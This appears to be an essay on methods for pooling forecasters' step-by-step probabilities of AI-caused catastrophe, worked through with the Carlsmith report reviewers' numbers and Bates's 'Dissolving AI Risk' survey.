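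Dietrich and List's survey is more favourable to the requirement, but only if the members share the same information. If each has separate evidence, they argue, even unanimity is questionable, because several experts who each reach 90% from independent evidence should together be more than 90% confident. In such cases, they recommend multiplying the experts' probabilities for each outcome and rescaling. The two orders can then give different results even if the forecasters agree completely. Suppose two people both answer 90% on each of two steps, and the analyst uses this rule, treating both answers to every question as equally likely beforehand. Pooling each step first gives 97.6%, and pooling their totals gives 94.8%.

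For people who have all read the same report on AI risk, shared information is probably the closer description, though some will know things that others don't. That may favour a logarithmic pool, but it doesn't favour step-first pooling. Logarithmic pooling over the three outcomes gives the first step a probability of 37.5%, while pooling the forecasters' odds for that step alone gives 50%. The probability of catastrophe is 41% with the linear pool, 18.75% with the logarithmic pool and 25% with step-first pooling.

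### Independence and conditional tables

Someone might also object that the linear pool can make two events dependent even when every forecaster thinks they are independent, which seems strange. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, give a small example. One person gives 50% to each of two events, and another gives 80% to the first and 60% to the second. Each thinks the events are independent, so their probabilities for both happening are 25% and 48%, which average 36.5%. But the averages for the separate events are 65% and 55%, which multiply to 35.75%. The difference of 0.75 percentage points is the covariance between the two people's probabilities for the first event and those for the second, and it makes the events slightly dependent in the pooled forecast.

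The logarithmic pool does better here. Over the four combinations of the two events, it gives 66.7% for the first event, 55.1% for the second and 36.7% for both, which is exactly the product of the first two before rounding. For the forecasters at 90/90 and 10/10, pooling all four combinations would give 25%, the same as pooling by step. But that requires each forecaster to give a probability for the second step if the first doesn't happen, and to believe that the first step makes no difference to it. In an AI risk chain that question may not make sense, since it would be odd to ask whether power-seeking AI systems disempower humanity in a world where nobody built them.

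The advantage is also limited to certain patterns. Pennock and Wellman show that if everyone agrees that two events are independent but that a third depends on both, a logarithmic pool will generally make the first two dependent. They also prove that no rule can preserve every such agreed independence between the basic events while meeting three ordinary conditions: unanimity, no dictator, and a relative probability for any two outcomes that depends only on what people think of those two.

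It isn't clear that a group should preserve every independence. Elkin and Pettigrew cite an argument by Kyburg and Pittarelli that a group that doesn't will accept bets that together are certain to lose money. But Dietrich and List, in their survey, question why a group should preserve an independence that is only an accident of the numbers. They find the requirement more plausible when the independence comes from the causal relations between the events. A reader's uncertainty about which AI forecaster to believe is itself a reason to treat the steps as related.

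Pennock and Wellman's other result, on Bayesian networks, bears more directly on step-first pooling. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which each event has a table of its probabilities conditional on the events that influence it. A chain of step probabilities is one row from each table in a very simple network. A step-first analyst averages the experts' numbers inside each table and leaves the rest of the network alone.

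In their example, one expert gives event A a 20% probability, and gives event B 40% if A happens and 60% if it doesn't. The other expert's numbers are 80%, 80% and 30%. Averaging the experts' numbers at each step gives 50% for A and 60% for B given A, so the pooled probability of both is 30%. If the experts describe the same beliefs starting with B, they give B 56% and 70%, and they give A, if B happens, about 14.3% and 91.4%. Averaging at each step now gives 63% × 52.9%, or 33.3%. Each expert's own probability of both events is the same in either order, 8% for one and 64% for the other, and these average 36%.

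Another kind of average wouldn't fix this. Pennock and Wellman prove that no rule can work separately within each table, depend only on what the experts believe, preserve unanimity and avoid a dictator. The reason is that the same event can be placed at the start of the network or at the end. At the start, its pooled probability must come from the experts' plain probabilities for it, as marginalization would require. At the end, its probability given everything else must come from their conditional probabilities, as external Bayesianity would require. Genest had already shown that these two requirements conflict.

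An analyst could reply that an AI risk chain has a natural order, since the damage comes before the disempowerment. That's a fair reply to the example, but the analyst still has to decide how finely to divide the chain. Carlsmith wrote the argument with both six steps and three. Aida and Bjorn's answers show how much this can matter if the analyst merges neighbouring steps within each person before averaging:

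| Number of steps pooled | Aida, each step | Bjorn, each step | Step-first total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 99% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 1% | 98.0% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 97.0% | 23.6% |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 94.1% | 47.1% |

The estimate rises eighteen-fold because of how the analyst laid out the questions. The linear pool of their totals is 47.1% throughout.

### What forecasting accuracy can settle

We can also choose an average by checking which has predicted best, instead of arguing about requirements. The evidence somewhat favours the geometric mean of odds. *Aggregating forecasts* reports that Satopää and colleagues found it beat some other methods, and that there is evidence that other methods outperform the arithmetic mean of probabilities. It still describes the theoretical case as not clear cut. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), an older review of research in forecasting, psychology,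 statistics and management science, concluded that combining forecasts can improve accuracy substantially and that simple methods often do reasonably well compared with complicated ones.

These findings are a reason to prefer one average over another for a question whose answer can eventually be checked. Probably no single average is best for every panel, because the best choice depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, makes a similar point with a patient who takes five tests for a disease. Updating on all five is easy if they are independent, but if a false positive on one makes a false positive on another more likely, treating them as independent leads to overconfidence. In practice the patient may not know how the tests are related, just as someone pooling forecasts often doesn't know how the forecasters' reasons are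 related. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, identify conditions under which a geometric pool matches what an ideal Bayesian would conclude from hearing everyone's opinions, but describe those conditions as restrictive.

Comparing averages on single yes-or-no questions can't show whether to pool before or after multiplying, because those questions have no steps to multiply. Even if such a comparison showed decisively that the geometric mean of odds is best, pooling the forecasters at 90/90 and 10/10 would still give 25% if done step by step and 17.2% if done on their totals.

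Scoring each step separately wouldn't settle it either. A forecast of the second step given the first can be checked only if the first step happens, so the scores for later steps come only from chains where the earlier steps happened. A method could also score well on each step and still give a bad product if the analyst checked it against how often the second step happens overall instead of how often it follows the first.

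A better test would use ordinary chains that resolve quickly, such as whether a candidate wins a party's nomination and then the election. Researchers could ask the same people for both step probabilities, calculate the total in each order, and score the totals against the outcomes, including chains that failed at the first step. But the results might not carry over to AI risk, because the gap between the two totals depends on how much the forecasters disagree and on whether the same people give high probabilities at every step. People who follow elections may disagree much less, or in a different pattern.

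Small probabilities make testing harder still. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event doesn't happen, the two figures from the superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions, 0.2% and 1%, score 0.000004 and 0.0001, which are almost equally good. If 1% were correct for a large set of similar but independent events, it would take about 2,500 of them for the expected advantage of the 1% forecast to reach twice its standard error.

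## The reviewers of Carlsmith's report, calculated both ways

Invented pairs of forecasters show how the gap arises, and the answers from the reviewers of Carlsmith's report can show how large it is when real people answer. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains reviews that Open Philanthropy requested and a table of each reviewer's probabilities for the six steps. There are twelve reviews, including Eli Lifland's, added in 2022, and Ben Levinstein's, added in 2023. The reviewers include philosophers such as David Thorstad and David Wallace, people who work on AI risk such as Nate Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo, and two anonymous reviewers (a software engineer and an academic computer scientist). An economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in this form.

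### The panel and its answers

Open Philanthropy picked the reviewers rather than sampling them at random from any group. According to a reply in the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, it approached a few people because it expected them to have well-developed views more pessimistic or more optimistic than the report's. It also wanted to know how thoughtful people from other backgrounds would react, and it invited reviews from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. It did not prioritise mainstream machine-learning researchers.

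Recruiting reviewers from both ends of the debate spreads out their answers, and a wider spread increases the gap between the two calculations. The gap is therefore probably larger here than it would be in a random sample of people who think about AI risk. Anchoring on Carlsmith's numbers would narrow the spread and reduce the gap. Every reviewer had read the report, and four of them gave exactly his 80% for incentives. A reader who tried the exercise in the comments admitted to anchoring on almost everything.

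Ben Garfinkel's completed copy of the questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, gives the wording of the questions. Each question from the third step on lists all the earlier steps as conditions. Near the end, a reminder of Carlsmith's own six numbers precedes a separate question about the overall probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 "from scenarios where all of 1-6 ...". A reviewer could answer it by multiplying their step probabilities or by making a fresh estimate.

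The table puts the nine reviewers who answered all six steps first, in order of the product of their answers.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% | 30% |
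| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
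| Soares | 85% | not asked separately | 95%, given timelines only | 95% for the last three steps together | (merged) | (merged) | 77% | above 77% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | at most 1.7% | 2% |
| Anonymous 2 | above 99% | 50% | no answer | above 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | none | below 0.001% |

Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, dated the reviewers' views to about July 2021, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. A panel answering today might well give quite different numbers, especially for timelines. The 2021 answers are still useful for comparing methods, since both orders of calculation use the same answers.

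### Six totals from nine people

Carlsmith's table lists individual estimates but no pooled figure. The figures below are new calculations from the nine complete rows, and neither Carlsmith nor the reviewers endorsed them. The last two columns repeat the calculation, one omitting the reviewer with the highest product and the other omitting the reviewer with the lowest.

| Average | Order | All nine | Without Kokotajlo | Without Thorstad |
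|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Step-first | 5.6% | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| Arithmetic mean | Person-first | 11.2% | 7.1% | 12.6% |
| Median | Step-first | 9.6% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Median | Person-first | 3.5% | 2.9% | 6.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Step-first | 4.6% | 2.7% | 10.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Person-first | 1.3% | 0.8% | 5.2% |

Pooling each step first halves the estimated risk with arithmetic means, but roughly triples it with medians or the geometric mean of odds. So the rule of thumb that step-first pooling understates the risk holds for this panel only with arithmetic means.

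The step-first mean of 5.6% is close to Carlsmith's own 5%, but none of the nine reviewers has a total between 3.5% and 9%. Six are below Carlsmith's figure or well under twice it, while the two most worried are at six times and more than eight times it. The mean could therefore easily be misread as showing that the reviewers agreed with Carlsmith on average.

The median of the reviewers' totals is Christian Tarsney's 3.5%. The medians for the six steps are 65%, 80%, 65%, 63%, 50% and 90%. Tarsney is at or below the median at every step, and no reviewer gave the median probability at all six. Multiplying the step medians gives 9.6%, which is higher than the totals of six of the nine reviewers.

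*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a 2023 article from a project on modelling the risks of transformative AI, gives "the median among the reviewers" as 9.15%. This is almost certainly the product of six medians, because the project's interactive model of Carlsmith's argument takes the median answer to each question among the reviewers a user selects. Only four of the twelve reviewers stated a total above 9.15%, though a reader would naturally take the figure to mean that half did.

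The geometric mean of odds has a different weakness, its sensitivity to very low estimates. Thorstad's total, about one in 4.5 million, is many times smaller than any other reviewer's, and removing this reviewer raises the person-first figure from 1.3% to 5.2%. Removing Thorstad barely changes the arithmetic mean, which is much more sensitive to Kokotajlo. Without Kokotajlo, its person-first figure falls from 11.2% to 7.1%. For each average, the order that gives the higher figure is still the same in all three columns.

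Some readers of the reviews thought Thorstad's number absurd. Another replied that extremely low probabilities are not wrong in principle, since a person has to spread 100% over a vast number of possibilities. A third commenter suggested being more wary of very low answers than of very high ones in a chain, because answering 100% has the same effect as leaving the step out, which nobody would find shocking. Thorstad's total depends mainly on two answers, 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. Replacing just those two with the panel's medians would raise the total to 1.4%. Because Thorstad has so much influence on this panel's geometric mean of odds, anyone using it needs a view on whether those two answers are well founded, and in particular whether 0.1% is more accurate than 1%.

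### Where the doubling comes from

The next table shows how the gap between the two arithmetic means changes from step to step. The reweighted means weight each reviewer's estimate by the probability that reviewer gave to reaching the step. The last column gives the covariance introduced at each step, in percentage points.

| Step | Plain mean | Reweighted mean | Combined weight of Kokotajlo and Lifland | Covariance |
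|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 62% | 62% | 22% | none |
| Incentives | 67% | 64% | 25% | −1.9 |
| Alignment difficulty | 52% | 62% | 36% | +3.7 |
| High-impact failures | 58% | 66% | 44% | +2.1 |
| Disempowerment | 53% | 74% | 59% | +3.3 |
| Catastrophe | 84% | 94% | 71% | +1.2 |

Before rounding, the plain means multiply to 5.6% and the reweighted ones to 11.2%.

The first covariance is negative. Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel doubted that people would be able to build the relevant AI systems by 2070, but both gave an 80% probability that there would be strong incentives to build them if it were possible. The first anonymous reviewer and Thorstad were much more confident than those two about timelines and less confident about incentives. If the chain had stopped after two steps, step-first pooling would have given the higher figure, 41.6% against 39.7%.

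After that, the same people tend to give the high answers. Kokotajlo and Lifland are above the plain mean on every remaining step, and Garfinkel is always below it. About half of the final gap comes from the disempowerment step, where the answers range from 0.5% to 95%. The first anonymous reviewer is an exception, with 10% for high-impact failures and 90% for disempowerment. That reviewer expected early warnings and feedback to prevent serious failures, which would explain the 10%. The 90% may be because a failure that got past those defences would be very hard to stop, though the table doesn't include that reason.

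By the last step, Kokotajlo and Lifland carry 71% of the weight, although they are only two of nine people. All nine start with a weight of one-ninth, so the calculation does not assume that these two are better forecasters. Their weight grows because the last average is conditional on AI having already disempowered humanity. They gave that outcome probabilities of 44% and 32%, while five of the others gave it less than 5%.

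Aschenbrenner put the last step at 50%, on the view that the values of AI systems that humans failed to correct would probably be only subtly wrong, and might even be better than ours. Step-first pooling gives that opinion one-ninth of the weight, while reweighting gives it about 1%, because Aschenbrenner thought the world had only a 1% chance of getting that far. The argument for the 50% may be good, but anyone who finds it convincing should use it to adjust the other reviewers' answers on that step directly, rather than rely on an equal-weight average to partly account for it.

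A reader who thinks the two most worried reviewers were overconfident should lower their starting weights. If each starts with half the weight of the others, the person-first mean falls to 8.0%. Without those two, the other seven reviewers give 2.8% step-first and 3.9% person-first, so most of the gap between the two methods disappears.

### Reviewers who left a step out or merged it

Nine complete rows out of twelve sounds like a good response rate, but leaving out the other three removes the most worried reviewer.

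In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares used the shorter, three-step version of Carlsmith's argument. Soares gave 85% for timelines, 95% for alignment difficulty given timelines, and 95% for an existential catastrophe from deployed systems given both, which multiply to 77%. Soares expected humanity to respond incompetently even if alignment was not especially hard, and thought most of the chance of survival came from the possibility that advanced AI takes longer to arrive.

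Person-first pooling can include Soares because it uses only each reviewer's total. Adding his 77% to the nine products raises their mean from 11.2% to 17.7%. Step-first pooling requires everyone to have answered the same questions. One way to do this is to merge the other reviewers' steps to match his, multiplying together each person's answers on incentives and alignment difficulty, and separately their answers on the last three steps. The match is rough, since Soares's version omits the question about incentives. Step-first pooling of the ten reviewers then gives 10.0%, still far below 17.7%.

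Merging also changes the results for the original nine, even though it adds no new opinions. Their step-first mean rises from 5.6% to 6.9%. The product of the medians falls by more than half, from 9.6% to 4.2%, and the geometric mean of odds falls from 4.6% to 2.4%. All three move towards their person-first values.

Some reviewers would have preferred fewer steps. Garfinkel found it hard to judge high-impact failures and disempowerment separately, because a trillion dollars of damage might come from a pandemic, a financial crash or a bad economic policy, which would be very different evidence about whether AI was about to take control. Garfinkel would rather have skipped the damage question and estimated disempowerment directly. Merging just those two steps within each reviewer's forecast raises the nine reviewers' step-first mean to 6.0%. This assumes that reviewers would have given the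 same combined answer to a single question, which may be wrong if they found the separate questions confusing.

Wallace answered five steps but left catastrophe blank. The five answers multiply to 1.7%, so Wallace's total can't be higher than that, and the stated 2% looks like that figure rounded. The missing answer hardly matters if the analyst pools person-first, since any answer from 0% to 100% would put the mean for ten reviewers between 10.1% and 10.2%. The step-first mean would vary more, from 5.0% to 5.6%, because Wallace's answer would make up a tenth of the average for catastrophe, even though Wallace thought the world would almost certainly never reach that step.

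The second anonymous reviewer is harder to include. This reviewer gave no answer for alignment difficulty and only bounds for several other steps. The reviewer's answer for catastrophe was far below 0.1%, while everyone else who answered gave at least 50%. According to a note in the table, this reviewer may have misread the question. One plausible misreading is to give the chance of the whole scenario happening instead of the chance that disempowerment, if it happened, would be a catastrophe. Correcting the answer on that basis would be guesswork, but entering 0.1% would lower the panel's average on the one step where the others largely agree.

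Averaging whatever numbers are in each column would avoid all these decisions, but it would be careless because each average would cover a different group of people. Soares would count only towards the timelines average, so his estimate of catastrophe, the panel's highest, would have almost no effect on the result. With each bound read as the value itself, this method gives a step-first mean of 5.0%.

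### Stated totals

An analyst can keep all twelve people by using the last column of the reviewers' table. If "above 77%" is treated as 77% and "below 0.001%" as 0.001%, the arithmetic mean of the stated totals is 16.8%, the median is 2.75% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.3%.

Treating the bounds as exact values affects these averages differently. If Soares meant 90%, the mean would rise to 17.9% and the median would not change. If the second anonymous reviewer meant zero, the mean would barely change, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to zero. Soares's and Kokotajlo's estimates account for about 70% of the sum used to calculate the mean, and the other ten estimates average 5.9%.

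The mean of the nine products is 11.2%, while the mean of the totals stated by the same nine people is 13.6%. Nearly all of that difference comes from Kokotajlo, whose answers multiply to 43.5% but who stated 65%. Adding the three reviewers with incomplete answers raises the mean stated total to 16.8%, and Soares is the only one of those three whose total raises the mean.

Kokotajlo wrote in the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that multiplying the six stages gave a somewhat less pessimistic picture than Kokotajlo's real view, because long chains of stages bias the estimate downward. Carlsmith's report also discusses this bias, which is sometimes called the "multiple-stage fallacy". The table also includes an argument for deferring at least a little to pessimists.

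Rounding is unlikely to explain a gap that large. With Kokotajlo's 77% for timelines, the other five probabilities would have to multiply to 84%, or average about 97% each, to give a total of 65%. The actual answers were 90%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 98%. If these answers and the stated total refer to the same six-step route, either some of the answers were too low or the total was too high, but we can't tell which from the numbers alone. Someone who trusts the multiplication will use 43.5%, and someone who shares Kokotajlo's worry about long chains will use 65%.

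For most of the other reviewers, the stated total provides no such check. Tarsney, Lifland, Nanda, Aschenbrenner and Thorstad all gave a total that matches the product once rounded. Garfinkel wrote only that the answers imply 0.4%. In the comments, Garfinkel was surprised that the number was so small, having expected closer to a couple of percent, and thought that the long chain of steps might have biased it downward somewhat. If Garfinkel had been asked for the total first, it might have differed from the product, by a much larger proportion than Kokotajlo's did.

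The stated totals may not all measure quite the same risk, either. Lifland's 30% covers only the six-step route, and Lifland put the risk of any existential catastrophe caused by AI at roughly 35–40%. Soares thought 77% a bit too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy and partly because a catastrophe could happen without meeting all three conditions, for example if someone accidentally released a dangerous system that nobody would have chosen to deploy. The "above" in Soares's total therefore includes some risk from outside the chain. Using the middle of Lifland's wider range instead of 30% would raise the mean of the twelve from 16.8% to 17.4%.

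## Mixing different people's answers into artificial forecasters

An analyst can also mix respondents' answers, taking one person's answer to the first step, another's to the second, and so on, to build a complete chain that nobody proposed. Bates did this in 2022 with a new survey in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* and put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 1.6%. Pooling the same survey step by step gives 18.7%. The online argument about Aida and Bjorn was about this essay.

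### Where the method comes from

Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe ought to contain many civilisations but we see no sign of them. People estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying several factors, and their guesses for some factors differ by many orders of magnitude. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord collected the published guesses for each factor. They then picked one guess per factor at random, multiplied the guesses together, and repeated this many times.

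The average of such runs can be very large even if many runs produce almost no civilisations. Bates explained this with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and makes ten billion civilisations on heads and none besides ours on tails. The average is five billion, but it wouldn't be surprising to see none, because that happens half the time.

The example doesn't carry over neatly to AI risk. For aliens, the chain gives a number, and the question is how likely that number is to be zero, whereas for AI the chain already gives a probability. As one commenter pointed out, if a coin flip decides whether the risk of extinction is 3% or 33%, the risk before anyone sees the coin is 18%.

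Mixing is useful in practice when the guesses come from different papers, because there may be no author who estimated every factor. But Bates's respondents saw nearly all the questions at once, so most had their own total.

### The survey

Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund. The fund put the probability of catastrophe at about 15% if advanced AI is built, and counted a move below 7% or above 35% as a major change. Because the contest question assumed that people would build such AI, Bates dropped Carlsmith's timelines step and the 2070 deadline. The fund also wanted to separate loss of control from misuse, so Bates added a survey question about the chance that nobody deliberately gives the AI a task that leads to human extinction, which brought the number of questions back to six.

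The survey went to readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, three websites where people often discuss AI risk. Forty-two people answered, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. The experts were more worried, almost entirely because of one question. They thought a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity about three times in four, while the others gave this roughly even odds. A disagreement confined to one question creates no covariance, so mixing experts with non-experts probably does little harm here. Mixing people who differ on several questions is more of a problem.

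Bates listed several flaws in the survey. Respondents understood "alignment" in different ways, and the questions included no instructions on how to treat the chance that some other disaster comes first. Some respondents also skipped questions.

Bates changed answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%, so that the geometric mean of odds would still work. Oddly, this makes a person who wrote 99.9% count as more certain than a person who wrote 100%. The choice of 1% also affects the estimate a little. With 42 respondents, changing one person's 0% to 0.1% instead would lower the final pooled odds by about 5%, and doing the same for several people would lower them further.

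A computer then built 5,000 artificial forecasters, drawing each answer from a randomly chosen respondent. With 42 people and six questions, there are up to 42⁶ possible combinations, or about 5.5 billion. More than half of the artificial forecasters' totals were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

### Six figures from one set of answers

The essay and the comments under it contain enough numbers to compare three ways of reaching a total, each with two kinds of average.

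| What the analyst pools | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each step, then multiplies | 18.7% | 9.74% |
| Real respondents' own products | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| Artificial forecasters' products | 1.6% | 9.65% |

The essay compared 18.7% with 1.6%. Bates supplied the respondents' own products and the 9.74% later, when commenters asked for them.

The two figures of about 9.7% agree for a mathematical reason. Take two forecasters who answer a₁ and a₂ on one step and b₁ and b₂ on the next. The product of the step averages is

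(a₁ + a₂)/2 × (b₁ + b₂)/2 = (a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂)/4.

The right-hand side is the average over every possible artificial forecaster, including the two that each match a real person. The same expansion works for 42 people and six steps. If the computer had gone through all 5.5 billion combinations, their arithmetic mean would have exactly equaled the product of the step means.

A commenter worked this out and predicted that Bates could get the mean without sampling. Bates multiplied the step means, got 9.74%, and attributed the difference from the sampled mean of 9.65% to missing answers. Sampling error alone could explain it, since the average of 5,000 draws from totals this spread out would typically differ from the true mean by about 0.2 percentage points.

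So for the arithmetic mean, the simulation is a slower way to do step-first pooling, and it misses the same covariance. Here, leaving out the covariance lowers the estimate by 7.6 percentage points, from 17.3% with person-first pooling to 9.7%. Person-first pooling raised the estimate by a similar proportion for Carlsmith's reviewers.

### Why the estimate fell to 1.6%

Bates attributed the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% to the large effect of low answers when the steps are multiplied together. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and even an answer of 100% on the last step would not raise that. Bates argued that people overestimate the risk because they expect high and low answers to cancel out.

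The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to real people. A respondent who gives five high answers and one very low one has a low total without any mixing. Pooling the respondents' own totals by the geometric mean of odds already gives 2.3%, which removes about 16 of the 17 percentage points without any artificial forecasters. Mixing accounts for the remaining 0.7.

Most of the fall therefore comes from pooling totals instead of steps, a change that never raises the geometric mean of odds. The 18.7% is a different summary of the same disagreement, though Bates described it as an estimate without uncertainty. In the comments, Bates called it "a tiny bit naughty" to get the table's last line by averaging each line and multiplying the averages, and said that other people had implicitly been doing the same.

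The forecasters at 90/90 and 10/10 show the same pattern on a small scale. Mixing their answers gives four equally likely artificial forecasters, with totals of 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%.

| What the analyst pools | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each step, then multiplies | 25% | 25% |
| The two real totals | 17.2% | 41% |
| The four artificial totals | 12.5% | 25% |

Mixing removes 16 points from the arithmetic mean but fewer than 5 from the geometric mean of odds. To see why, write the pooled odds as a fraction:

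pooled odds = geometric mean of everyone's p / geometric mean of everyone's (1 − p),

where p is a forecaster's total. Mixing cannot change the top of this fraction. Every answer turns up equally often among the artificial forecasters, and a geometric mean of products depends only on which answers go in, not on how they pair up. In the small example the top is 9% both times. Only the bottom changes, from 43% for the real pair to 63% for the artificial four, because mixing leaves fewer forecasters who are nearly certain of catastrophe.

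Apart from missing answers and sampling error, then, the whole difference between 2.3% and 1.6% must come from the probabilities of *no* catastrophe. The geometric mean of odds doesn't show the effect of mixing well when most of the totals are low. The arithmetic means of 17.3% and 9.7% suggest that the respondents' answers were related, whereas 2.3% and 1.6% alone would make them look nearly unrelated.

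### The dispute over correlation

The essay acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". It gave an example of correlated events, in which alignment might be easier if the first advanced AI turned out to be a simulated human brain. The commenter who invented Aida and Bjorn was instead worried about correlation between each person's answers. If some people are more optimistic throughout, drawing each answer from a different person produces combinations that hardly anyone believes.

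Bates called this the strongest argument against the method and replied with a table of correlations between answers to the survey questions. The answers were more correlated than chance would produce, and more of the correlation was positive than negative, which Bates accepted as some evidence of a general tendency to optimism. But most of the correlation involved the alignment question. Bates argued that the result would hold even if one or two steps were redundant, and the commenter found the table reassuring.

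The table should have been less reassuring than it looked, because it highlighted only statistically significant correlations, and with 42 respondents a correlation has to be above about 0.30 to qualify. Suppose each of the six questions had an average answer of 68%, so that the averages multiplied to 9.74%, and a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. If all 15 pairs of questions had a correlation of 0.25, the table would highlight none of them, but together they would raise the average total by about 64%, from 9.74% to 16%, before counting any pattern that involves three or more questions.

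Another commenter noticed that one person had given two of the three lowest answers in the table of Carlsmith's reviewers. The commenter suggested calculating correlations between the logarithms of the probabilities, since people multiply the answers. Bates pointed out that the correlations came from the new survey, not from the reviewers, and counted how many answers below 10% each respondent had given. Five people gave one such answer, two gave two, two gave three, and one gave four.

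The clustering here is quite strong, although Bates thought there was too little of it to change the conclusion. These ten people gave 19 low answers, and three of them gave ten of the 19. If the 19 had fallen at random among the 252 possible answers, we would expect fewer than one person to give three or more.

Mixing affects the claim Bates cared about most, that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. One answer below 10% is usually enough to bring the total below 3%. Only 24% of the real respondents gave such an answer, but at least 37% of all possible artificial forecasters include one, because mixing spreads one person's low answers across several forecasters. The share of "low-risk worlds" therefore depends partly on the mixing, even though the geometric mean hardly does.

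### Comparing artificial forecasters with real ones

A third commenter suggested that Bates multiply each respondent's six answers and compare the results with the artificial totals. The two distributions would be the same if people's answers to different questions were unrelated. The commenter added that mixing produces more chains, which may be useful in a small survey, but also breaks up correlations between answers. An analyst might want to erase those correlations if they reflect errors in reasoning, and keep them if they reflect how the world is structured.

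Bates compared the averages and reported 2.3% and 17.3% for the real respondents, against 1.6% and about 9.6% for the artificial ones. Bates concluded that correlation might be lowering the result by around 50%, "give or take", and that an error of this size was tolerable when the uncertainty covers a factor of ten or more.

Whether it is tolerable depends on the use. It made no difference for the contest, since both geometric means are below 7% and both arithmetic means are between 7% and 35%. The choice of average determined whether the survey's result conflicted with the fund's view. But it would matter to someone comparing the risk with a threshold of 10% or 15%, because 9.7% is below either threshold and 17.3% is above it.

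The essay's other checks couldn't have settled this. In one, Bates shifted each of Carlsmith's original answers randomly by up to 1% and found that mixing them reproduced Carlsmith's total. This confirms that the method does nothing when there is almost no disagreement, but the shifted answers include no optimists or pessimists to mix. In another, Bates merged some of each respondent's steps, leaving four, and found somewhat fewer very low totals but much the same geometric mean of odds. This check is relevant because merging keeps each person's answers together. But the top of the fraction stays the same after merging, and the geometric mean would have been fairly stable whether or not the correlations mattered.

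### Trimming the extreme answers

A commenter asked how much the result depended on outliers, noting that a group of experienced forecasters had recently dropped its highest and lowest estimates before averaging. Doing so seemed more necessary in an open survey, where some respondents might have put little thought into their answers. If one person gives extreme answers to three questions, they affect only that person's total among the real respondents, but mixing can spread them to about three times as large a share of the artificial forecasters' totals.

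Bates removed the top and bottom tenth of the answers to each question, about four at each end, and reran the simulation. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Very low totals became much rarer, although the distribution still leaned towards low risk. Bates called this an important limitation that the essay had overlooked.

So about four low answers per question account for most of the difference between a risk of 1.6% and 7%, and they affected this average much more than the mixing did. After trimming, only the answers about disempowerment still differed by a factor of ten or more.

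The low answers may still be right. Bates doubted that anyone knows these probabilities to within a factor of ten. He pointed out that even after a clinical trial, doctors are often unsure whether a new cancer drug is better than the existing ones. Another commenter replied that we probably do know most of them that well, because anyone who could show convincingly that one of Carlsmith's steps was below 10% would have a good chance at the contest's main prize. The commenter has a fair point that such an answer would be surprising, but a step's probability could be below 10% even if that is hard to show.

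Multiplication alone produces some of the lean towards low totals. One commenter multiplied six random numbers between 10% and 90%, thousands of times, and mostly got results under 5%. More than four in five such products are below 3%, although the numbers have nothing to do with AI. Readers interpreting the shape of Bates's distribution should compare it with the distribution of these random products.

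### The criticism in 2023

Bates later entered the essay in another contest, run by Open Philanthropy. It was one of two essays, out of 135 entries, to win a $25,000 third prize (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Schukraft cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and several readers criticised Bates's essay in the comments.

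Ted Sanders, another entrant, was surprised that the essay had won. Sanders accepted the argument about aliens but thought that splitting a probability into probabilities of probabilities and then taking a geometric mean produced a lower number without new information. After rereading the essay, Sanders saw that it used the geometric mean to pool survey answers, and agreed with Jaime Sevilla that the greater error was treating the steps as independent.

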